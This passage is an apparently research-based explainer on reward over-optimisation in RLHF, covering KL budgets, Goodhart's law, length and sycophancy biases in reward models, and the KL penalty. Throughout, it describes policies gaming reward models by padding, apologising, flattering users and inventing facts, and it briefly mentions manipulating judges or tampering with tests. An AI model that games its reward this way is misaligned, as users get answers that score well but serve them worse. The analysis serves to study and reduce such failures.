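Even with 60,000 samples, best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of only 10 nats. PPO changes the policy step by step, and some of the changes are unrelated to the reward. If the policy starts using a different but equally good phrase, the KL divergence rises and the reward stays the same. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on behaviour.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence, for one safety task and one summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to this limit on both tasks. PPO stayed well below it, as did direct preference optimisation and GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value function.

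According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the best-of-n formula above gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence, so the real value can be smaller.

Gao and colleagues found that the results for PPO and best-of-n matched more closely when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL divergence. At first, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs of the same method, where it gave clean trends.

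### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the team allows, then the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

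The proof uses a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A policy receives the M comparisons and then selects a response to the prompt. Two separate limits apply to its expected gain over μ.

- **The KL budget.** A standard inequality links the change in an average to the KL divergence. Here it says that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a limit of σ√(2K).
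- **The data.** M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so each of them is worth μ on average. It can't do better than choosing the best of the responses it knows about, and the best of that many normal draws beats the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) had already proved the first limit more generally, for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

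To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. This uses all M comparisons and ranks the responses, so the policy can pick the best suitable one. The data limit in this construction is ln(p√(2M)), about half the upper bound when M is large, so the gains differ by a factor of at most about √2.

Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the useful KL budget according to the upper bound, and about 1.15 nats according to the construction. In best-of-n, drawing ten times as many samples increases the KL by about 2.3 nats. With p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from 11.0 to 13.3 nats, but raises the largest possible gain in quality by only about 10%.

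The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

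For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so returns to data clearly diminish very fast. The evidence for √log M over plain log M is weaker. Log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and fit slightly better than √log M when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is nearly linear in log M over this range of M. With the larger proxies and clean labels, however, √log M fit significantly better.

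The number of comparisons, the variety of prompts and the amount of reward model training all increased together as the datasets grew, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reward model received one training update on the smallest dataset, which had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and 500 updates on the largest, which had 1,000 prompts. More comparisons on the same few prompts might help much less.

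A team can't use this result to decide when to stop PPO. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the reference policy's responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, and they left policy training to future work. PPO uses KL divergence less efficiently than these methods, so it would probably gain less from 2.3 extra nats. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a team can use the formula to estimate how the KL budget changes with more data, but not to calculate the budget itself.

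The bound also implies that once K passes the data limit, a larger budget leaves the gold reward flat rather than lowering it. In the researchers' construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the available comparisons, so optimising it further does no harm on average, which is not true of real reward models.

### Can a team predict the peak before training?

To fit α and β, a team must train a policy and measure its gold reward at several distances from the reference policy. By the time the constants are reliable, the team may already have seen the peak. The formula is more useful for a series of similar runs. Since β changes smoothly with reward model size, a team could fit it on small reward models and estimate the peak for a larger one. But Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warned that other settings might give different trends.

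Another possibility is to estimate the curve from the reference policy alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the gain of a policy that optimises the KL-penalised reward perfectly:

gain in gold reward = Cov( r_gold , e^(r/λ) / E[e^(r/λ)] ),

where r is the proxy reward, λ is the KL coefficient, and the covariance and the average E are over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. In practice, a team would sample many responses, score each with both reward models, and give more weight to those with a high proxy reward. The weighted average of the gold scores, minus their plain average, estimates the gain. Repeating the calculation with smaller and smaller values of λ traces the curve without any training.

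This method still needs gold scores, but only for one set of responses. It also describes an ideal policy, and PPO fell well short of that ideal in the same paper. Sampling is also a problem at large distances. At 20 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 500 million times as probable as it was under the reference policy, so even many thousands of responses sampled from the reference policy would probably include nothing like it.

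Predicting the peak is more practical for best-of-n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore rise to a peak and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm finds the best n using a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores.

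An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so choosing the highest-scoring response can never lower the true reward. Whether quality peaks depends on which responses the proxy gets wrong.

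### A gold model is not a person

All these curves plot a larger model's scores for the outputs. Writing online, Leo Gao listed three gaps between a policy and what people want: the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses, it doesn't fit its training labels perfectly, and the labels may not reflect what people intend. The gold-reward experiment includes the first two gaps but not the third, which Gao thought plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty.

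Raychev and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the choice of gold model. Their gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked whether it agreed with people about the policies' stories. In one of the better runs by its ratings, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The researchers also used a different judge to compare the best stories from policies trained with each of their two kinds of judge. The gold judge had rated one group of stories clearly higher, but the second judge chose that group in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. Another gold model might have put the peak at a different step or ranked the runs in a different order.

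## Why does training find the reward model's errors?

The score is PPO's only information about a response's quality. If the reward model overrates a bad response, PPO makes that response more probable, just as it would with a good one. Such a mistake can be so rare that it barely affects the reward model's test results, yet after enough training the overrated responses can make up most of the policy's output.

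### How a rare mistake becomes common

A toy example shows the steps. Suppose that the reference policy gives three types of response to a prompt:

- Ordinary responses (89.9% of samples) have a true quality of 0 and a score of 0.
- Good responses (10%) have a true quality of 1 and a score of 1.
- Overrated responses (0.1%) have a true quality of −1 but a score of 2.

In each round, a simplified version of PPO multiplies each response's probability by e^(0.1 × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

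| Round | Good responses | Overrated responses | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 61% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 39% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 60 | 20% | 80% | 1.79 | −0.60 |

At the start, a batch of 1,024 responses contains about 102 good ones and one overrated one, so almost all of the early gain in reward is real improvement. But the overrated responses multiply faster because they score higher. Around round 34, the average proxy reward passes 1, which is the score of a good response. From then on, good responses have a negative advantage, and training makes them rarer while the proxy reward keeps rising.

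In a real run, the policy can also move towards responses that the reference policy would almost never write, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that their reward model had learned from a small number of comparisons, drawn from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

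Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this in their over-optimised run. The reward scores drifted from their original distribution and developed a long tail, and the responses fell outside the range the reward model was trained on.

### Noise reduces the gain but doesn't reverse it

Gao and colleagues classified the possible causes using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides Goodhart's law into regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial forms.

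In the regressional form, the proxy reward X̂ is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. Picking responses with a high X̂ selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If X and Z both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the fraction is 1/2, so a proxy gain of 2 brings an expected true gain of 1. This also follows from symmetry, because X and Z have the same distribution and each contributes half of the 2 points on average. If the noise had three times the variance of the true reward, the expected true gain would be 0.5.

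The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means a better response on average. Optimising against this kind of reward model would improve responses less than the scores suggest, but more optimisation would never make the responses worse. Gold rewards did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. The formula also holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded, but it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous.

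In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. If the policy then adds words but no information, the score rises without any improvement in quality. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

### Extrapolation can make quality fall

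The extremal form occurs when a pattern in the reward model's training data does not hold outside that data. For example, suppose that an answer's true quality is Q = 2ℓ − ℓ²/2, where ℓ is its length in hundreds of tokens. Quality rises up to 200 tokens, as the answer covers more of the question, and then falls as the extra text becomes mostly padding. The training data contain only answers of 50 to 150 tokens. Suppose that the reward model learns the straight line r = ℓ + 0.5, which stays within 0.125 of the true quality in that range.

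| Length (tokens) | Proxy reward r | True quality Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 5.5 | −2.5 |

For any two answers of different lengths in the training range, this reward model gives the better one a higher score, so its accuracy on held-out pairs is 100%. If PPO lengthens the answers from 100 tokens to 200, they improve. At 300 tokens they are no better than at the start, and at 500 they are far worse. The reward model's error is (ℓ − 1)²/2, so it grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the training data.

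Gao and colleagues thought that extremal Goodhart was the main reason their gold rewards fell, and that it accounted for most of β in their formula. On this view, β is smaller for larger reward models because they extrapolate better. The explanation fits the curves, but none of the experiments separated the four forms of Goodhart's law. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they had also seen optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

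In the adversarial form, the policy manipulates the reward model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues didn't think their GPT-3 models could do this, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could. The 2026 taxonomy by Wang and colleagues has separate categories for manipulating a judge and for tampering with the tests or tools that produce the reward. But over-optimisation doesn't require manipulation or tampering. In both toy examples, the policy just does more of whatever scored well.

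### Real reward models overrate length

To test for length bias, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. (An appendix gives slightly different figures, 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost the same, at 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people. Over all the edits, the reward model was only about two points behind people, so an overall average would have hidden most of the bias.

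In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this kind of bias contributes to PPO's results. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with preferences based on upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with synthetic preferences). They sorted responses from before and after PPO into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the scores within each group. Making responses longer moves them into higher-scoring groups, whereas improving them in other ways raises the scores within groups.

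| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The share was much lower on Stack, probably in part because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

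The last row comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues used no learned reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. The policy did about as well as one trained with ordinary PPO. The judges were language models simulating human annotators and may be biased towards long answers, but length can't fully explain the result. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model did worse on WebGPT and RLCD (48% and 52%), even though those responses were longer than the ones from length-only training. Training for length must therefore have changed the responses in other ways that improved the judges' ratings.

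The bias towards length was much stronger in the reward models than in their training data. A rule that always picks the longer response would match only 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions during training and found that the models never became confident about most pairs. The longer response had won in most of the pairs they did learn to predict confidently. Their confident mistakes were usually on pairs where the shorter response had won. Length seems to be easy to learn, while whatever decides the other pairs is hard. Removing the length imbalance from the data didn't reliably weaken the bias. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

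Some of the extra length is useful because a longer answer can contain more information. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their PPO models' summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model's summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time. The reward models in the later study were weak, with accuracies between 61.5% and 80%, so that study's percentages may not apply to better reward models.

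### Apologies, goblins and other shortcuts

Length is the best-studied flaw, but policies exploit many others. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which earned inflated scores, and the training run collapsed. The paper presents this as a single illustrated case without measurements, and its main experiments used algorithms related to PPO.

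A reward model can easily learn a shortcut like this from preference data. *UNMASK* (2026) introduces a method for finding surface features that predict labels, and applies it to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. In the safety part of the benchmark, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, which had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the label without error. A reward model trained on similar data could become very accurate by rewarding apologies. Huang and colleagues don't report how their reward model learned the shortcut, so this is only a possible explanation.

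Another of Stiennon and colleagues' tests compared a good summary with the same summary plus "What should I do?" The posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time. This may help explain why the policy at 250 nats, which was trained against an earlier reward model of the same size, so often ended its summaries with a plea for help. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model usually got this test right, but a larger model can have flaws that a smaller one lacks. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller one.

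Reward models can also reward confident falsehoods. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs where their reward models disagreed most with people. In the Chinese pairs, the response that the reward model scored higher was noticeably longer and usually contained some invented facts. In the English pairs, the reward model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information. For example, when a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi biscuit, it scored a response that called kleicha a porridge above one that asked for more details.

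More recent reward models still have these problems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five of them for sycophancy, using only questions that each model got right when the user expressed no opinion. All five became more likely to favour a wrong answer when the user suggested it, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. When the researchers varied these features one at a time, the preference model disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations.

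A flawed reward can affect a deployed product too. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The cause was a reward signal for the "Nerdy" personality that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the signal and filtered the training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

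These features are often correlated, so correcting the reward for one may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length can redirect optimisation towards other features that the reward model overrates, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

### Why high accuracy doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it prefers the same response as the labeller. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy can be misleading. They trained their reward models for 1,000 steps, about one pass through the data. Accuracy after 200 steps was already comparable to accuracy after 1,000, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step model. They published no figures for these runs. The reward model also supplied the starting weights for PPO's value function, so a poor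 value function may have contributed to the unsatisfactory results.

A reward model's accuracy depends on which responses the test pairs contain. In the toy example with overrated responses, the reward model correctly ranks 98.9% of pairs sampled from the reference policy, ignoring pairs of equal quality. The same reward model's accuracy is 61% on pairs sampled from the policy at round 30, and below 4% at round 50. Pairs from the reference policy contain too few overrated responses to reveal the reward model's errors.

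The choice of test pairs affects a reward model's measured accuracy even without any training. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models score close to chance on the hardest setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs may therefore depend heavily on style.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. A pair counts as one error whether the reward model scores the bad response 0.1 or 10 points above the good one. In the simplified version of PPO, a lead of 0.1 raises the bad response's odds relative to the good one by 1% per round, while a lead of 10 multiplies them by 2.7.

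*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. If a bad response scores higher than the best one, maximising the proxy reward can lead to reward hacking. If it scores above the policy's current average but below the best response, the policy can stall near it for a while. The run can then look as if it has reached its limit when it hasn't.

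Experiments confirm that accuracy is a weak guide to how well a reward model works in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality, and accuracy didn't fully reflect over-optimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several other studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better language models.

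*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings of the same models after PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. All three are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six models were compared without ties. If there were only six, even the highest correlation could easily be due to chance.

The results in *RewardBench 2* suggest that the relationship between the reward model and the policy matters more. Six of the reward models came from the same family as the policy and had trained on the kinds of prompts used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Other reward models, which came from a different family or had trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but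 worse in PPO. This may be because best-of-n only chooses among the reference policy's responses, and their scores were reliable for those responses but not for what the policy wrote later.

Held-out tests still give some indication of robustness. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to best-of-n selection from 1,000 samples, regardless of model size and amount of data. Unlike accuracy, the loss penalises confident mistakes more than uncertain ones. But all of these reward models had the same architecture and were trained on labels from the same gold model. Reward models from different developers vary much more, so two with the same loss may not be equally robust.

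## What does the KL penalty do, and can it replace early stopping?

Reward models become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses in their training data. The KL penalty limits that movement by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy. But where the policy ends up depends on the proxy reward, so a team that wants to choose λ once and train indefinitely still needs an independent measure of quality to know whether λ is right.

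### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is J(π) = E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π_ref). The policy that maximises it is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of e^(r(x,y)/λ) over the reference policy's responses and makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r = λ log(π\*/π_ref) + λ log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

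J(π) = λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's responses and reweights them by score. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. λ controls how strongly the scores count but doesn't correct them, so at every value of λ an overrated response becomes more likely relative to a better response with a lower score.

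The penalty protects mainly against responses that the reference policy would hardly ever write. A response that starts out a million times less likely than another must earn 13.8λ more reward to become equally likely. That is 1.4 points when λ is 0.1, but only 0.14 when λ is 0.01.

Since only r/λ appears in the formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. The same coefficient can therefore constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another, depending on how widely the scores are spread.

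At the optimum, another nat of KL divergence from the reference policy would add less than λ points of proxy reward. Lowering λ therefore moves the optimum further from the reference policy, whether or not this improves true quality.

The earlier toy example with overrated responses shows the consequences. There, 10% of the reference policy's responses were good, and 0.1% had a true quality of −1 but a score of 2. These are the optimal policies for several values of λ:

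| λ | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Same policy without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 | Round 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Round 20 |
| 0.33 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.48 | Round 30 |
| 0.2 | 4.17 | 1.56 | −0.19 | Round 50 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 | Round 100 |

Quality is highest when the KL coefficient λ is about 0.35. When λ is 0.1, the reward model overrates nearly every response, even though the full KL penalty is subtracted from the reward.

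The last column follows from how training worked in that example. Each round multiplied a response's probability by e^(0.1 × score), so n rounds multiply it by e^(0.1n × score). The resulting policy is the optimum for λ = 10/n. In this idealised case, a penalty and early stopping produce the same policies, so choosing the right λ is as hard as choosing the right round.

In practice, PPO only approximates the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap with a 124-million-parameter policy and a known reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text was. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by e^(r/λ). After two million training samples, PPO was still well short of the optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap. How far a run ends up from the reference policy can therefore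 depend on its length as well as on λ.

### Holding the policy at a chosen distance

Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust λ during training:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target , −0.2 , 0.2 )

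λ_{t+1} = λ_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The update multiplies λ by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02, a 2% increase. If the measured divergence were 3 nats, λ would fall by 2%. Changes are smaller close to the target, so at 6.6 nats λ would rise by only 1%.

Because no update changes λ by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The clip also limits the effect of any single noisy measurement. But a policy that starts to move quickly can go well past the target before λ rises enough to slow it.

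Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 nats to make stories more descriptive and 10 nats to make them more positive. For summarisation they fixed λ instead, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In the story tasks, labellers judged only the style of a continuation. The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference policy in effect partly defined a good response. Early stopping isn't designed to do this.

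This kind of controller can keep a policy near 6 nats, but it can't determine whether 6 nats is a good target. Training also continues after the policy reaches the target, and the policy can keep replacing some changes with others that earn more proxy reward at the same KL distance.

### Does a penalty produce better policies?

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of λ, and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. A larger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was the same as without a penalty. They concluded that the effect on gold reward was "akin to early stopping".

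At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. This may be because a penalised run needs more steps to reach a given KL divergence and exploits the proxy's errors during the extra steps. Gao and colleagues had no explanation for why PPO's clipping, which also slows changes to the policy, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

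The result can't hold for every reward model, because if the proxy were perfect, a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence would mean a higher gold reward too. Gao and colleagues also warned that the finding might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and had seen some evidence of this.

Zheng and colleagues viewed the penalty more favourably. They compared several ways of constraining a 7-billion-parameter policy that had become over-optimised in unconstrained runs. Training converged with all of them, but only two kept it stable for a long time. These were a KL penalty with a coefficient (λ) of 0.05 and a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. The bonus was very sensitive to its settings and had no obvious advantage, so they recommended the KL penalty and called it critical for stability and longer training. They contrasted this result with earlier work by Anthropic,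 which had used a coefficient of 0.001 and, by their account, had seen no significant effect.

Their full recipe, which also normalised and clipped the rewards, ran for 10,000 steps. On safety prompts, people preferred the resulting English model 62% of the time and the supervised one 5% of the time. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. These results are for the whole recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

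Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO for two passes through the data. They used DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, to judge how often the policy's responses beat those of the supervised model. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

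Most of this disagreement disappears when we compare the sizes of the penalties. Anthropic's result is what we would expect from those sizes. At 20 nats from the reference policy, the penalty is 0.02 points with λ at 0.001 and 1 point with λ at 0.05. If scores typically vary by about a point, the first penalty is negligible and the second is not. In the runs by Wolf and colleagues where the gold score collapsed beyond 200 nats, λ was 0.0001, so the penalty at 200 nats was also only 0.02 points.

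Fu and colleagues' result is also compatible with Gao and colleagues'. Fu and colleagues compared runs after the same amount of training, while Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence. Suppose quality follows Gao and colleagues' PPO curve and peaks at 20 nats. After two passes through the data, a run with a small λ might have reached 80 nats and kept 61% of the peak gain, while a run with a larger λ might have reached only 10 nats and achieved 95% of it. The second policy would have a lower proxy reward and a higher win rate, even though both policies would be on the same curve. To show that the penalty did more than limit how far the policy moved, Fu and colleagues would have needed to compare policies at the same KL divergence.

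Zheng and colleagues' finding also partly fits this account, because a run that stays close to the reference policy can continue for longer before quality falls. It is harder to explain why their responses improved greatly while the KL divergence stayed almost at zero, when the summarisation models that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers liked were 14 and 18 nats from the reference policy. If Zheng and colleagues' figure is an average per token, it could still amount to several nats per response. Otherwise, their policy improved with far less KL divergence than those in the other studies. Nobody has repeated Gao and colleagues' comparison in Zheng and colleagues' set-up, so a penalty may still improve quality at a given KL distance under some PPO settings.

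A run without a penalty passes through a range of distances, so it supplies checkpoints on both sides of the peak in quality. A penalised run settles near one distance, so finding the best distance requires a separate run for each value of λ. This can take many runs, because a modest change in λ can change the distance several-fold, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' runs. However, a settled run is less sensitive to the exact step at which it ends. A penalty can replace early stopping if the team already has a λ that worked with a very similar reward model, dataset and policy. Otherwise, the team has to measure quality to choose λ, and it could use the same measurements to choose a checkpoint.

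### A small KL divergence can hide a large change

KL divergence is an average over responses, so a big change in something rare has little effect on it. If training raises the probability of an output from q to p and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs alone, the KL divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the reference policy produces an output once in a million responses, raising its probability to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. The output itself contributes 0.01 × log(10,000) = 0.092 nats, and the slightly lower probability of all other outputs subtracts about 0.010. A chatbot that writes a million responses a day would then produce this output 10,000 times a day instead of once. Few teams would notice the change on a KL curve that usually reaches 5 or 10 nats.

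Producing the same one-in-a-million output more often requires a larger KL divergence, but not a prohibitive one. The divergence is 1.1 nats when the output makes up 10% of responses, 6.2 nats when it makes up half and 13.8 nats when it makes up all of them. Stiennon and colleagues' final models, which were good, were at least 13.8 nats from their reference policies. A KL budget large enough for useful training therefore also allows a policy that gives that output every time.

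The penalty will not stop the first of these changes if the output scores well. With λ at 0.1, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats lowers the reward by 0.008 points. An output that appears in 1% of responses offsets this if it scores 0.8 points above the average.

The divergence is also an average over prompts. A policy could move 13.8 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not change on the rest, and the average would be about 0.14 nats. If the reward model's flaw affects only medical questions, the medical answers could change a lot while the average stays low.

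### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty for making a rare output common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so the risk of over-optimisation depends on how high rare outputs can score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turned this into a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, writing the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Financial returns are an example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

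If the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c.
2. These responses add at least about t × c/t = c to the average reward.
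3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)).
4. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t. As t rises, the cost therefore shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at c or more.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of such scores from one in a billion to 1%, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it requires only 0.0003 nats. Both policies gain at least about 10 points. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, which is a light tail, the same gain would require about 9.9 nats at a threshold of 1,000, and a higher threshold wouldn't reduce that.

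A second theorem shows that if true quality V is light-tailed, the change in its average goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Together, the two results mean that when quality is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more quality than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

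If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty weight λ goes to zero. Over-optimisation isn't a problem in this case, because a weak enough penalty can achieve any level of quality.

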